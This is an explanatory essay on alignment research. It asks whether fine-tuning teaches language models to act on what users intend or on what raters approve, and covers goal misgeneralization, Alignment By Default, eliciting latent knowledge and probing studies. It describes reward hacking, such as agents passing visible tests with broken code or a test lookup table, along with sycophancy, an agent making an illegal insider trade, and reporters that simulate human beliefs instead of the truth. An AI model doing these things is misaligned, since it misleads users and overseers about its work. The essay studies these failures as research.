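# Human intent and human approval as rival concepts in pretrained language models

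## How one set of ratings can teach two different concepts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developers have trained further to answer requests. The text a model learns from contains a lot of information about what people ask for and mean, but also about what pleases them, what earns a good mark and what a hurried reader takes for a good answer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about which of these a model ends up acting on. Some hope that the model already has a concept of what a user wants, and that a little further training is enough to make the model act on it. Others worry that the same training could equally well make the model act on a concept of what people approve of.

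### From text prediction to ratings

In pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large share of the internet's text. Nobody labels any of the text as true or helpful at this stage. The network predicts better with every pattern it learns, including how programmers fix code and how reviewers write about code they like.

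Fine-tuning is all training that adjusts a model after pretraining. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes the usual order. Developers first train the model to reproduce good answers to a fairly small set of prompts. Then they ask raters, people who judge the model's outputs, to rank several answers to the same prompt, and they train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training raises σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the rater preferred y⁺. The formula includes the order of the answers but not the rater's reasons for it.

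In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, so this stage mostly reworks what the model learned in pretraining. Scores can also come from other sources, such as a program that runs automatic tests on code. A "grader" is any source of scores, whether a person, a program or another model.

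### A coding assistant and its rater

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that counts the days between two dates. The rater approves the code based only on whether it passes three visible tests. All three tests happen to use dates in 2025, which was not a leap year.

The intended concept is the one the designers want the assistant to act on. Here it is "code that works", meaning code that gives the right count for any two dates. A proxy concept is a different concept that earns the same training signal most of the time, in this case "code the rater passes". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that one can recognize in other contexts, and both examples fit that definition.

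| | Passes the visible tests | Fails the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Works | The function handles leap years. Both concepts favour it. | The function is right, but a test contains a wrong expected answer. Only "code that works" favours it. |
| Does not work | The function gives every February 28 days. Only "code the rater passes" favours it. | The function crashes. Neither concept favours it. |

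In the top-left and bottom-right cells the two concepts agree, so a rating there gives no reason to prefer either. They differ only in the other two cells, where the rater is wrong, approving the February bug and rejecting the correct function. Suppose that of 1,000 ratings, 980 fall in the cells where the concepts agree, while the rater approves broken code in 15 and rejects working code in 5. "Code that works" then matches 980 of the ratings, and "code the rater passes" matches all 1,000. More ratings from the same rater would not help. Evidence for the intended concept has to come from another source, such as a second set of tests or a rater who thinks of leap years.

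Code that passes its tests but does not work is common in practice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the held-out tests that combined those features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests checked filtering, joining and grouping separately, while the held-out tests ran queries that needed several at once. Every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

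Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, that is, collecting the score without doing the task. That seems too strong, because their weaker models showed larger gaps, which one would also expect if those models simply failed to make the parts fit together. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how such cheating emerges in training, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes ordinary false positives, caused by incomplete tests, from passes an agent got through shortcuts such as editing the tests or looking up the original fix. A programmer who forgot leap years and one who noticed that the tests never check them can write the same function, so the table's classification of code doesn't show why a model wrote it.

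### Correct ratings can still teach the wrong goal

Suppose the rater passes every correct function in the training set and fails every incorrect one. A model trained on these ratings could still learn the concept "code the rater passes". It would behave well until it was given a task where the rater would pass faulty code, such as a date function that omits February 29, 2028.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of failure, in which a model trained on correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal. The paper contrasts this with specification gaming, where the designers' scoring is at fault. Its definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the model to have an internal goal. The coding assistant is exposed to both failures, because its rater gives wrong verdicts when intent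 and approval differ, and verdicts that don't distinguish the two when they agree.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels with a moved coin are the game's off-diagonal cells, but unlike the date-counting rater, the game always gave the reward for the coin.

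Ratings may fail to teach a model which of two concepts is intended if the cases that distinguish them are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a situation "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can reduce reward under the true goal. Suppose such situations make up a share α of training and reward runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing elsewhere, so its average reward is at most α below that of the best possible agent. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can end with any agent within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, it can end with the proxy-pursuing agent. If distinguishing situations then make up a larger share β after release, and the agent loses more than C in each, its average loss is more than βC.

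Abdel Sadek and colleagues claim only that training can teach the proxy, and they do not estimate how often it will. They also assume that the reward is reliable in situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A rater who runs only visible tests breaks that assumption, so the assistant's position is worse than the one they analyse.

### Three proxies

"Code the rater passes" has close relatives, and an experiment on one of them need not carry over to the rest.

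A related concept is what the user wants to hear, which can differ from what the user wants. For example, a user who wants a working program insists that the bug is in the calendar library when it is in their own code, and the assistant agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

Approval from the rater or grader is a separate target, because the grader may be a program, which can't be flattered. An assistant with this target would write to pass the three tests, whatever the user's mood.

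A model could also learn to produce answers that look correct, with tidy code, sensible names and a confident explanation. Looking correct is a property of the answer and involves no particular judge, so the model could learn this without representing any rater.

These proxies can coincide. If the only signal is a thumbs-up button, the user is the rater, so pleasing the user also pleases the rater. If a rater reads code without running it, approval depends almost entirely on whether the code looks correct. If a test suite grades the code instead, its appearance doesn't matter. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that one model may use different targets in different settings. It may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks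 that resemble its training. The study calls a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model acts the same as one that follows its developers' intentions for as long as the grader and the developers agree.

### Looking inside the model

Behaviour on the diagonal cannot distinguish the two concepts, so many researchers examine the network itself. At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations, with 2,560 entries in the small model Qwen3-4B. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes a concept.

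It helps to picture each list as a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions. For many concepts researchers have found a direction, a line in that space along which the concept grows stronger or weaker. The usual way to find one is simple. Collect inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

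Here h is the list of activations and v is the direction. How far a new input's activations lie along v indicates how strongly the input has the property. Barez and colleagues say the idea that concepts are directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts with curved or otherwise more complicated representations.

Researchers use directions mainly for probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier, often little more than a direction and a cut-off, trained to tell from the activations whether a property is present. In steering, researchers replace the activations h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets how much of v is added, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

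A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore what the probe picks up. Which information the probe has found is also not always clear. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports the objection that a probe may track another feature that correlated with the intended one in its training data. Steering is better evidence of use, though imperfect. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that works on one task may fail on another, and that steering along it can disturb several features at once. If removing a direction has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since it may hold the same information elsewhere.

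In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for a correctness direction in six models that write programs by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. At the best layers, a passing attempt scored higher along the direction than a failing attempt at the same problem about 68% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so those layers did carry information about correctness. Steering one of the models toward "passing" lowered the share of its programs that passed from 43% to 39%, and steering it toward "failing" lowered it to 30%. The researchers suggest that this happened because broken programs share a label but need different repairs. The study is small, but it shows that a signal can be readable in a model and still be useless for steering it.

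In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems before it had written any code. On the same kind of measure, the probe scored 0.88, while prompt length alone scored 0.66. The probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. Since no code existed yet, the probe may well have been detecting how hard each problem was for the model rather than whether code was correct.

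These studies label a program correct if it passes its tests. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), who compared many ways of extracting such a direction in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, state that they use the test suite as a proxy for correctness. A probe trained on those labels has the same weakness as the date-counting rater. It would be equally accurate whether it had found "code that works" or "code that passes", and only programs from the off-diagonal cells, labeled by some better source than the tests, could show which one it had found.

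The model may well have concepts of both human intent and human approval. Højmark and colleagues expect any capably trained model to represent the user, the grader and the developer, because they take these to be natural abstractions. These are concepts that many different learners would form, since they summarize the information that matters at a distance. Højmark and colleagues argue for this without measuring it, but it is plausible for a network that has learned from so much text about customers, examiners and employers. Fine-tuning would then not need to create a concept of approval or of working code. If pretraining has also supplied concepts of what flatters a user and what merely looks right, and most ratings fit all of these concepts, which one does fine-tuning attach the model's behaviour to?

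## The argument that pretraining supplies the intended concept, and the first objection

John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argued that fine-tuning has some chance of settling on the intended concept because pretraining will already have supplied it. He put the chance of ending up with an aligned AI at about 10% if AI development carried on with more data, more computing power and whatever methods seemed to work. He wrote about human values in general, which are much broader than what one user wants from one piece of code, but the steps of the argument are the same.

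### Why trees are easy to find in a network

A model that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict whatever they do, so in one sense it would contain everything there is to know about their values. But nobody could point to those values in the simulation without what Wentworth calls the embedding, a rule for picking a high-level thing out of a model's low-level details. He thinks a good enough predictor is bound to contain human values somewhere, and that the hard part is pointing to them.

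A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees, but none of its variables stands for "tree". Neural networks trained only to predict often have something that stands for "tree", such as a single neuron or a direction in their activations. This happens across a fair range of network designs and datasets, so it can't be a peculiarity of one network.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Most facts about a tree, such as the positions of its molecules or the exact pattern of its bark, make no detectable difference to anything far away, because noise in between drowns them out. The facts that do make a difference fit into a short summary. If X is the full state of the tree, Y is something far away and f(X) is the summary, then

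P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Anyone who has the summary can predict distant things as well as someone who has tracked every molecule. "Tree" is a natural abstraction because roughly the same summary works for predicting many different distant things. Networks have limited room to pass information around, so networks of different designs predict better if they use such summaries. A molecular simulation doesn't need them because it keeps track of all the detail.

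Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, mostly accepted this in a review published beneath *Alignment By Default*. His example of an unnatural concept is "head or thumb but not any other body part". People can form that concept, but it would never occur to them while making sense of a photograph. Byrnes thinks naturalness comes in degrees and depends on the learner as well as the world. A learner that expects patterns to recur, and to be localized in space and time, will find different concepts from one that doesn't. He thinks future AI systems will share those expectations with people, so he still predicts a lot of overlap in their concepts.

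Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that human values are part of the information it summarizes, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. Human values may seem a poor candidate for a natural abstraction because evolution assembled them from whatever habits happened to help people reproduce, but evolution also produced trees, which are just as messy inside. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his doubt was about whether natural abstractions are the right way to think about the question.

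### Using values to predict the ratings

Any data people collect about what humans want is only a proxy for it, so a model that fits the data perfectly also learns the raters' mistakes, as the coding assistant would from its three visible tests.

Wentworth suggested that a pretrained model that already has a simple embedding of values could earn a good score in fine-tuning by relying on it, so fine-tuning may do little to teach it anything else. The model would then be using its concept of values as a proxy for the ratings, which are themselves the designers' proxy for values.

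This works only if the quality of the data falls within a certain window. The ratings have to be good enough to indicate values rather than something unrelated, but noisy enough that the model can't work out how the raters produced them. A model that could do so would score higher by imitating the raters. Wentworth said this window might not exist. He also expected most objectives that people train on to miss it, because they are such poor proxies that a little data can distinguish them from human values.

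His main hope was that developers would try many objectives and keep those that produced models that seemed to do what people wanted. He saw that this has the same problem at a higher level, since it favours models that look right to their developers. He called this problem deception, though he didn't mean that the model necessarily intends to deceive anyone, and he expected it to be the main way the plan would fail.

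| Outcome | Wentworth's estimate | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained for prediction have a simple embedding of human values | About 70% | Nothing further |
| Fine-tuning produces a model aligned with those values | 10–20% | A simple embedding exists |
| The whole path works in the short term | About 10% | Nothing further |
| The whole path works in the long term | Perhaps 5% | Nothing further |

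Multiplying the first two rows gives 7% to 14%, which fits Wentworth's overall figure. The long-term figure is lower because the aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody would have a reliable way to check that it was aligned. Even if the embedding were certain to exist, he would expect the path to fail at least 80% of the time. In the best-known argument for alignment by default, then, Wentworth is fairly confident that pretraining supplies the intended concept but quite pessimistic about what fine-tuning does with it.

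### The model also learns what people say

One reader objected in the comments that an excellent predictor would have a concept of what people say about values as well as a concept of human values. It would probably have several such concepts, for different groups. If the ratings come from what people say, these concepts will match the ratings better than human values do, and having several makes it more likely that one of them is the best match.

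Wentworth replied that he basically agreed, and that this was exactly why he expected the path to fail even if natural abstractions exist. When the reader asked whether the 10–20% estimate came from this problem, he said it did. (The reader also proposed temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, so that fine-tuning would be more likely to find the concept of values.)

The objection also weakens the argument's appeal to noise, which was supposed to stop the model from inferring the data-collection process from the ratings. A model that has read vast numbers of product reviews, exam reports and code reviews already has a good concept of what earns approval. Fine-tuning would only have to pick out that concept, as it would have to pick out values. Noise might still hide the quirks of particular raters, such as testing only dates in 2025, but it seems much less likely to hide raters'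 general preference for code that looks finished.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed the post, restated the optimistic argument in terms of how many labels a learner needs. Learning a complicated concept from scratch takes many labeled examples, but it takes far fewer if the learner has already found a simple way to express the concept by studying unlabeled data. In the ideal case, twenty yes-or-no labels are enough to pick one concept out of a million, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. This advantage of pretraining applies just as much to the concept of approval, and labels that fit both intent and approval can't distinguish between them.

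People handle this kind of ambiguity by guessing the more obvious concept. Byrnes gives the example of a person who doesn't share your language and points to one power outlet and then another. You would assume they mean power outlets, not places you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver, although both fit. The guess works because only one of those concepts comes readily to mind. But "what the user wants" and "what the user will approve of" both come readily to mind, and people have written plenty about each, so it isn't clear that the intended concept has that advantage.

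The objection shows that the ratings can favour a concept of what people say, but not that a model will always adopt one, since most ratings may fit both that concept and the intended one. The objection is also weaker if the scores don't come from human opinion. A very thorough set of hidden tests for the date function would reward "code that works" more consistently than "code that a reviewer would like".

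### What Wentworth claimed about values

Wentworth later wrote that nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, meaning that people care about things like trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident that values themselves are natural abstractions, because cultures differ far more about values than about what counts as a tree.

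In a later comment he said that the 70% had been for this claim about inputs, together with the general hypothesis that natural abstractions exist, and that he would now put it at 85% or more. In the original post he had assigned the 70% to a simple embedding of "human values", so the higher number does not mean that he had become more confident about values. He also didn't think the distinction defeated the argument, because on his account the path requires only that values be simple to specify for a system that already has the right abstractions for everything people care about.

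Byrnes thought even 10% was much too high. He noted that "human values" could mean what an ideal philosopher would arrive at after very long reflection, and he wouldn't recognize that concept if someone showed him ten examples. It could also mean whatever people mean by the phrase. A model that has read enough human writing will certainly have that second concept, but the concept is full of contradictions, and Byrnes expects that a system pursuing it would produce many displays of virtue and little real improvement. He preferred to point AI systems at concepts such as "I am trying to do what my programmer wants me to try to do".

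That is close to the intended concept and probably an easier target than values. But pretraining probably supplies a concept of approval just as readily, so narrowing the target from values to intent makes it more likely that the model has the intended concept but does little to rule out approval as a rival.

### Represented, easy to find, and used

People who discuss this argument often conflate three claims about a concept such as "code that works". The first is that the model represents the concept. The second is that the concept is easy to find, so that something simple, such as one direction, distinguishes it from similar concepts. The third is that fine-tuning makes the model's answers depend on the concept.

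Each claim can be true even if the next is false. The molecular simulation represents human values, but nobody could find them in it. Miglani and colleagues found that a signal for code correctness can be readable without being useful for steering. Wentworth doubted that researchers would recognize the embedding of values if they saw it, because nobody has settled what kind of mathematical object values are. His 70% estimate is for the concept existing and being simple to read off, and his 10–20% estimate is for its use.

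### The case from recent models

Optimists can now cite evidence from years of fine-tuned models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) makes perhaps the boldest claim. He argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and that a little training on values then pushes them into a "good attractor", a state that further training tends to preserve. He says he is fairly but not fully convinced.

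Part of his evidence is an experiment by Apollo Research in which a ChatGPT-based trading agent, under pressure from its managers, made an illegal insider trade. Instructions that strongly discouraged such trades reduced their rate to nearly 0%, and instructions that strongly encouraged them raised it to nearly 100%. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent was trying to do what the firm intended and had guessed that the firm wanted the trade. That may be right, but he also compares the agent to a subordinate who pleases a manager while leaving the manager able to deny everything. This comparison fits an agent seeking approval at least as well as one following intent, and either would have followed clear instructions.

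A reader who replied to a more pessimistic essay made a related argument from constitutional training, in which developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. In the reader's view, such a short description could work as well as it does only if pretraining had already given the model a large and well-specified concept of goodness. Anthropic uses such a document to train its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and states that it plays a crucial role in training.

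Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the most careful case for the reuse of pretrained concepts in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of characters, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. This explains why models trained to write insecure code without being asked also began to express a wish to harm people. It also explains why the effect disappeared when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code, since writing it on request is not evidence of malice.

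There is also evidence from inside the models. Marks and colleagues report that features extracted from a pretrained model usually represent similar concepts after fine-tuning. They also describe a direction associated with being an AI assistant that exists before fine-tuning, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They warn that the evidence may be lopsided, because current tools may be worse at detecting concepts that a model learns from scratch in fine-tuning.

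If they are right, fine-tuning does tend to use what pretraining supplies, the step Wentworth was least sure about. But pretraining also supplies flattering characters. Marks and colleagues cite researchers who found features for sycophancy that were active on human examples in the pretraining text. Strengthening these features made the Assistant sycophantic. An agreeable answer that earns a high rating is evidence for both a helpful character and a flattering one. Marks and colleagues also consider a model that learns to switch between characters until it finds one that keeps the user engaged. Such a system could pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it.

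Two further results from Anthropic show that what a model reads before fine-tuning strongly affects its later behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on invented documents about a model specification, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour even in tests that looked nothing like them. A different intervention reduced the misbehaviour that one evaluation measured but did not improve results on separate audits.

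These results support the idea that fine-tuning builds on concepts the model already has, but they are less favourable to alignment by default. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuning data left open which values the model would adopt, and documents that the developers had deliberately added determined the outcome. If ordinary pretraining reliably supplied the right concept and fine-tuning reliably selected it, the added documents should have made little difference.

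### Hubinger's reply

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees with the optimists that most models of the time were pretty well aligned. He had also become less worried that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model, and lowered his estimate of the chance that this would lead to catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%.

Hubinger replies that the good behaviour comes from situations in which people can still check the model's work. When a reviewer can see what is wrong with an answer, developers can correct it. The misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote their reasoning openly. He expects such checking to get harder as models become more capable and better at recognizing tests. Intent and approval likewise rarely differ while reviewers can judge answers accurately.

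Hubinger also doubts that fine-tuning will always be well described as selecting a character from pretraining. He thinks the description holds when there is fairly little reinforcement learning. Training a model to run a business for profit over a long period would directly reward gathering resources and influence, and could produce an agent unlike any character in the pretraining text. In early 2024 he gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Marks and colleagues likewise expect that much more fine-tuning could weaken their account, although they had not noticed this during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up fine-tuning.

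Hubinger still sees a use for concepts that a model acquires before fine-tuning. By default, he argues, the model has no information about what the reward is for, so training searches blindly through its existing behaviours until one works. Developers could make the search easier by first teaching the model in detail about the character they want. As an example, he cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues used invented documents to teach a model about "reward model sycophants", AIs that cater to the preferences of reward models. They then trained it to show some of the traits in the documents, and it showed the others as well, so the method worked, in this case with a proxy as the concept.

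## What decides which concept fine-tuning uses

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked in 2021 how a model that knows the truth might still report what people believe. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines training an AI to make money and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 to its owner's bank account. The owner trains it only on questions that people can answer reliably. But if the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to be told that.

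Two policies would do well in this training. Under the intended policy, the AI answers honestly to the best of its ability. Under the instrumental policy, it games the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss measures how far an answer is from a person's answer, the AI predicts what a person would say. If raters score the answers, it writes whatever they will score highly, as an assistant would if it acted on the concept "code the rater passes". The policies differ only on questions that people would get wrong.

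### Label errors and reused machinery

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Christiano, 2021) gives two reasons why fine-tuning might produce the instrumental policy instead of the intended one. In its example, a model watches several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People write the training answers after watching the later video. Suppose someone is blackmailing Alice off camera, and the model can tell. The intended policy would report this if asked, but the instrumental policy would leave it out, because it gives the answer of someone who had seen only the video.

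One reason fine-tuning can favor the instrumental policy is that people make predictable mistakes when they write the training answers. The instrumental policy reproduces these mistakes and the intended policy doesn't, so the instrumental policy fits the data better. Christiano notes that even a small advantage in fit will eventually dominate if the dataset is large enough. Only mistakes that the model can detect create this advantage, though. If a person counting the chairs in a room misses one that is out of sight, and the model has no information about that chair either, the wrong answer doesn't push the model toward predicting what people would say. More capable models will presumably detect more mistakes.

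The other reason is that the instrumental policy can reuse the model's existing ability to predict people. A model that predicts the world well can already predict what people will write in the training set, so the instrumental policy only has to locate that prediction. The intended policy also needs rules for translating the model's knowledge into ordinary language. In Christiano's made-up example, describing the model's knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits, the intended policy takes 10,000 more, and the instrumental policy takes only 1,000 more. Training that prefers simpler solutions would then produce the instrumental policy even if every label were correct.

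He also sketched a remedy in which a developer trains one model with two outputs, an honest answer and a prediction of what a person would say, and requires the two to agree on questions that people answer correctly. Very few possible models of people would use language correctly, so this requirement also narrows down the model's picture of people. By his figures, it removes 10,000 bits and brings the total to a trillion plus 1,000, the same as for the instrumental policy alone. Even a perfect remedy would therefore only remove the handicap. Evan Hubinger worked on the idea with Christiano and then described numerous problems with it, and patches for some of them, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Christiano soon wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded, though he was still fairly optimistic that some approach could deal with both reasons.

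### When the model and the rater see the world differently

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem in an AI that guards a diamond. The AI's predictor works out what a security camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. Its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine.

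The reporter could learn to be a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator reads the predictor's internal picture of events and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. If the developers train the reporter only on simple cases and label them all correctly, the two have the same loss, so the labels don't favour the direct translator.

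Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's. In their easy case, the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, so the translator can search for the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. If the predictor used less familiar concepts, the translation would have to be longer, with no obvious limit on its length. The human simulator needs no translation because it reasons from the video to a conclusion as a person would, and the complexity of that reasoning depends only on how people think. It could therefore be the simpler reporter even if the predictor contained no model of people that it could reuse.

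They work through an example in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. People in this world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, which takes much less space when the patterns are large.

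The researchers also tried to design penalties that would make training prefer the direct translator, including penalties for complexity and computing time. They found a counterexample to each, though they thought some counterexamples were weak. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. This also fails when the human simulator is much simpler and faster, because it can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers.

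It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Their concepts may therefore be close to people's, as Wentworth's argument about natural abstractions implies. A short translation between the two would then be enough, and the argument from mismatch would be much weaker. Christiano and colleagues reply that researchers can recognize only some of the computations inside large language models, and that the unfamiliar part might grow as models improve. Even if the concepts matched perfectly, predictable errors in the labels would still be a problem.

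### Fit, simplicity and ease of reading

At least three factors affect which concept fine-tuning uses. The first is how well each concept fits the labels. Predictable errors in the labels favour approval, while labels from a better source, such as thorough hidden tests, can favour the intended concept.

Simplicity also matters, measured by how much fine-tuning has to add to the pretrained model. In Christiano's example the translation into language is the complex part, and a language model has probably learned much of it already. It has probably also learned a lot about people's judgements. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a pretrained language model to a predictor of camera images. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the internet, and then training data. To predict the text well, the model has to represent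 both the events and the process that records them. A reviewer's opinion is part of that process, so richer pretraining should reduce how much fine-tuning has to add for either concept.

A concept can be simple to specify but hard to read out of the network. Whether a program looks tidy is visible in the text, while checking whether it handles leap years means working through what it does. Human approval can also be the harder concept to read out. In the diamond example, a predictor may have computed that a thief has taken the diamond long before it computes whether the thief left a clue on the video. A direct translator could answer at that point, while a human simulator would need the later result.

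Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to this as well. A skilled thief might tamper with the camera first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera shows a false picture, people will certainly think the diamond is safe, although nobody can yet say whether it will be. So ease of reading doesn't generally favour honesty, and researchers have to measure how easily particular concepts can be read in particular models.

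### A worked example in bits

In a made-up example, a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 yes-or-no labels, each recording whether a rater approved a program. On 200 of the programs (2%), the rater makes a predictable mistake, such as overlooking leap years. The rater's random slips also flip each label with probability d.

The two candidate concepts are "the program works" and "the rater approves". Both allow for slips, so each gives a probability of 1 − d to the label it predicts. They predict the same label for 9,800 programs, so those labels can't favour either one. On a disputed program, the label matches the approval concept with probability 1 − d. When it does, the approval concept gains log₂((1 − d)/d) bits of evidence over the intended concept, and when a slip flips the label it loses the same amount. Its average gain on each disputed program is therefore

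(1 − 2d) × log₂((1 − d)/d)

Each bit of evidence for a concept doubles its odds. If training is biased toward simple concepts, each extra bit needed to specify a concept halves its odds. Fine-tuning therefore uses the intended concept only if that concept is simpler than approval by more bits than the disputed labels provide as evidence for approval.

| Random slips (d) | Approval's gain per disputed label | Gain over 200 disputed labels |
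|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 bits | About 1,300 bits |
| 10% | 2.5 bits | About 510 bits |
| 30% | 0.5 bits | About 98 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With Christiano's made-up numbers, the approval concept already takes 9,000 fewer bits to specify, so the disputed labels only add to its lead. But if pretraining has made both concepts easy to specify, and fine-tuning only has to choose among about a million concepts the model already has, specifying one takes about 20 bits. Even if the intended concept is simpler by the full 20 bits, four disputed labels outweigh that advantage when d is 1%, and 41 do when d is 30%. Rich pretraining therefore makes small differences in fit matter more, because the difference in simplicity left to offset them is small.

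Random slips do help the intended concept, as Wentworth's argument for a window of data quality suggests, but only a little. Raising the slip rate d from 1% to 30% cuts the approval concept's lead by a factor of 13, from about 1,300 bits to about 100. It also makes the labels less informative about everything else. The approval concept's total gain over a coin toss, across all 10,000 labels, falls from about 9,200 bits to about 1,200, so its lead falls only from about 14% of that gain to about 8%. Collecting 13 times as many labels would restore the lead of 1,300 bits.

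Using the same rate of slips for both concepts slightly favours approval. If the intended concept is given its own, somewhat higher rate, approval's lead falls from 1,300 bits to about 1,100 at d = 1% and barely changes at d = 30%.

### What the calculation leaves out

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps that each aim to reduce the loss, rather than by listing concepts and choosing the one with the shortest description. In a comment beneath Christiano's post on honest answers, a reader objected that "spending bits" makes sense if training picks from a finite set of models, but not if it moves gradually through a continuous space. Christiano's post offers a way to connect the two pictures by treating gradient descent as roughly fitting the data while staying close to the starting weights. A "simple" concept is then one that the network can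 start using after a small change to its weights, which fits the idea that pretraining makes some concepts easy to use. But nobody has converted the size of such a change into bits for a real pair of concepts, so the 20 bits above could be far off.

The calculation also compares only two concepts, but the model could instead learn the intended concept plus some exceptions. Memorizing which 200 of the 10,000 programs the rater misjudges would take about 1,400 bits, more than the 1,300 bits it would gain. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, one short rule about leap years might cover all of them. The model would then write working code except where its rater overlooks leap years, a much narrower failure than doing whatever earns approval.

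The calculation's most important omission may be that it covers only predicting labels, so it describes a reward model better than the language model that the reward model helps to train. A perfect reward model would learn the approval concept, because it is trained to predict raters. The language model has to write the answers, and some of the rater's mistakes don't change the reward for a correct answer. In the earlier date-function example, the rater approved broken code in 15 ratings and rejected working code in 5. An assistant that can always write working code loses no reward in the first 15, because the rater would have approved a working program too, but it does lose reward in the other 5.

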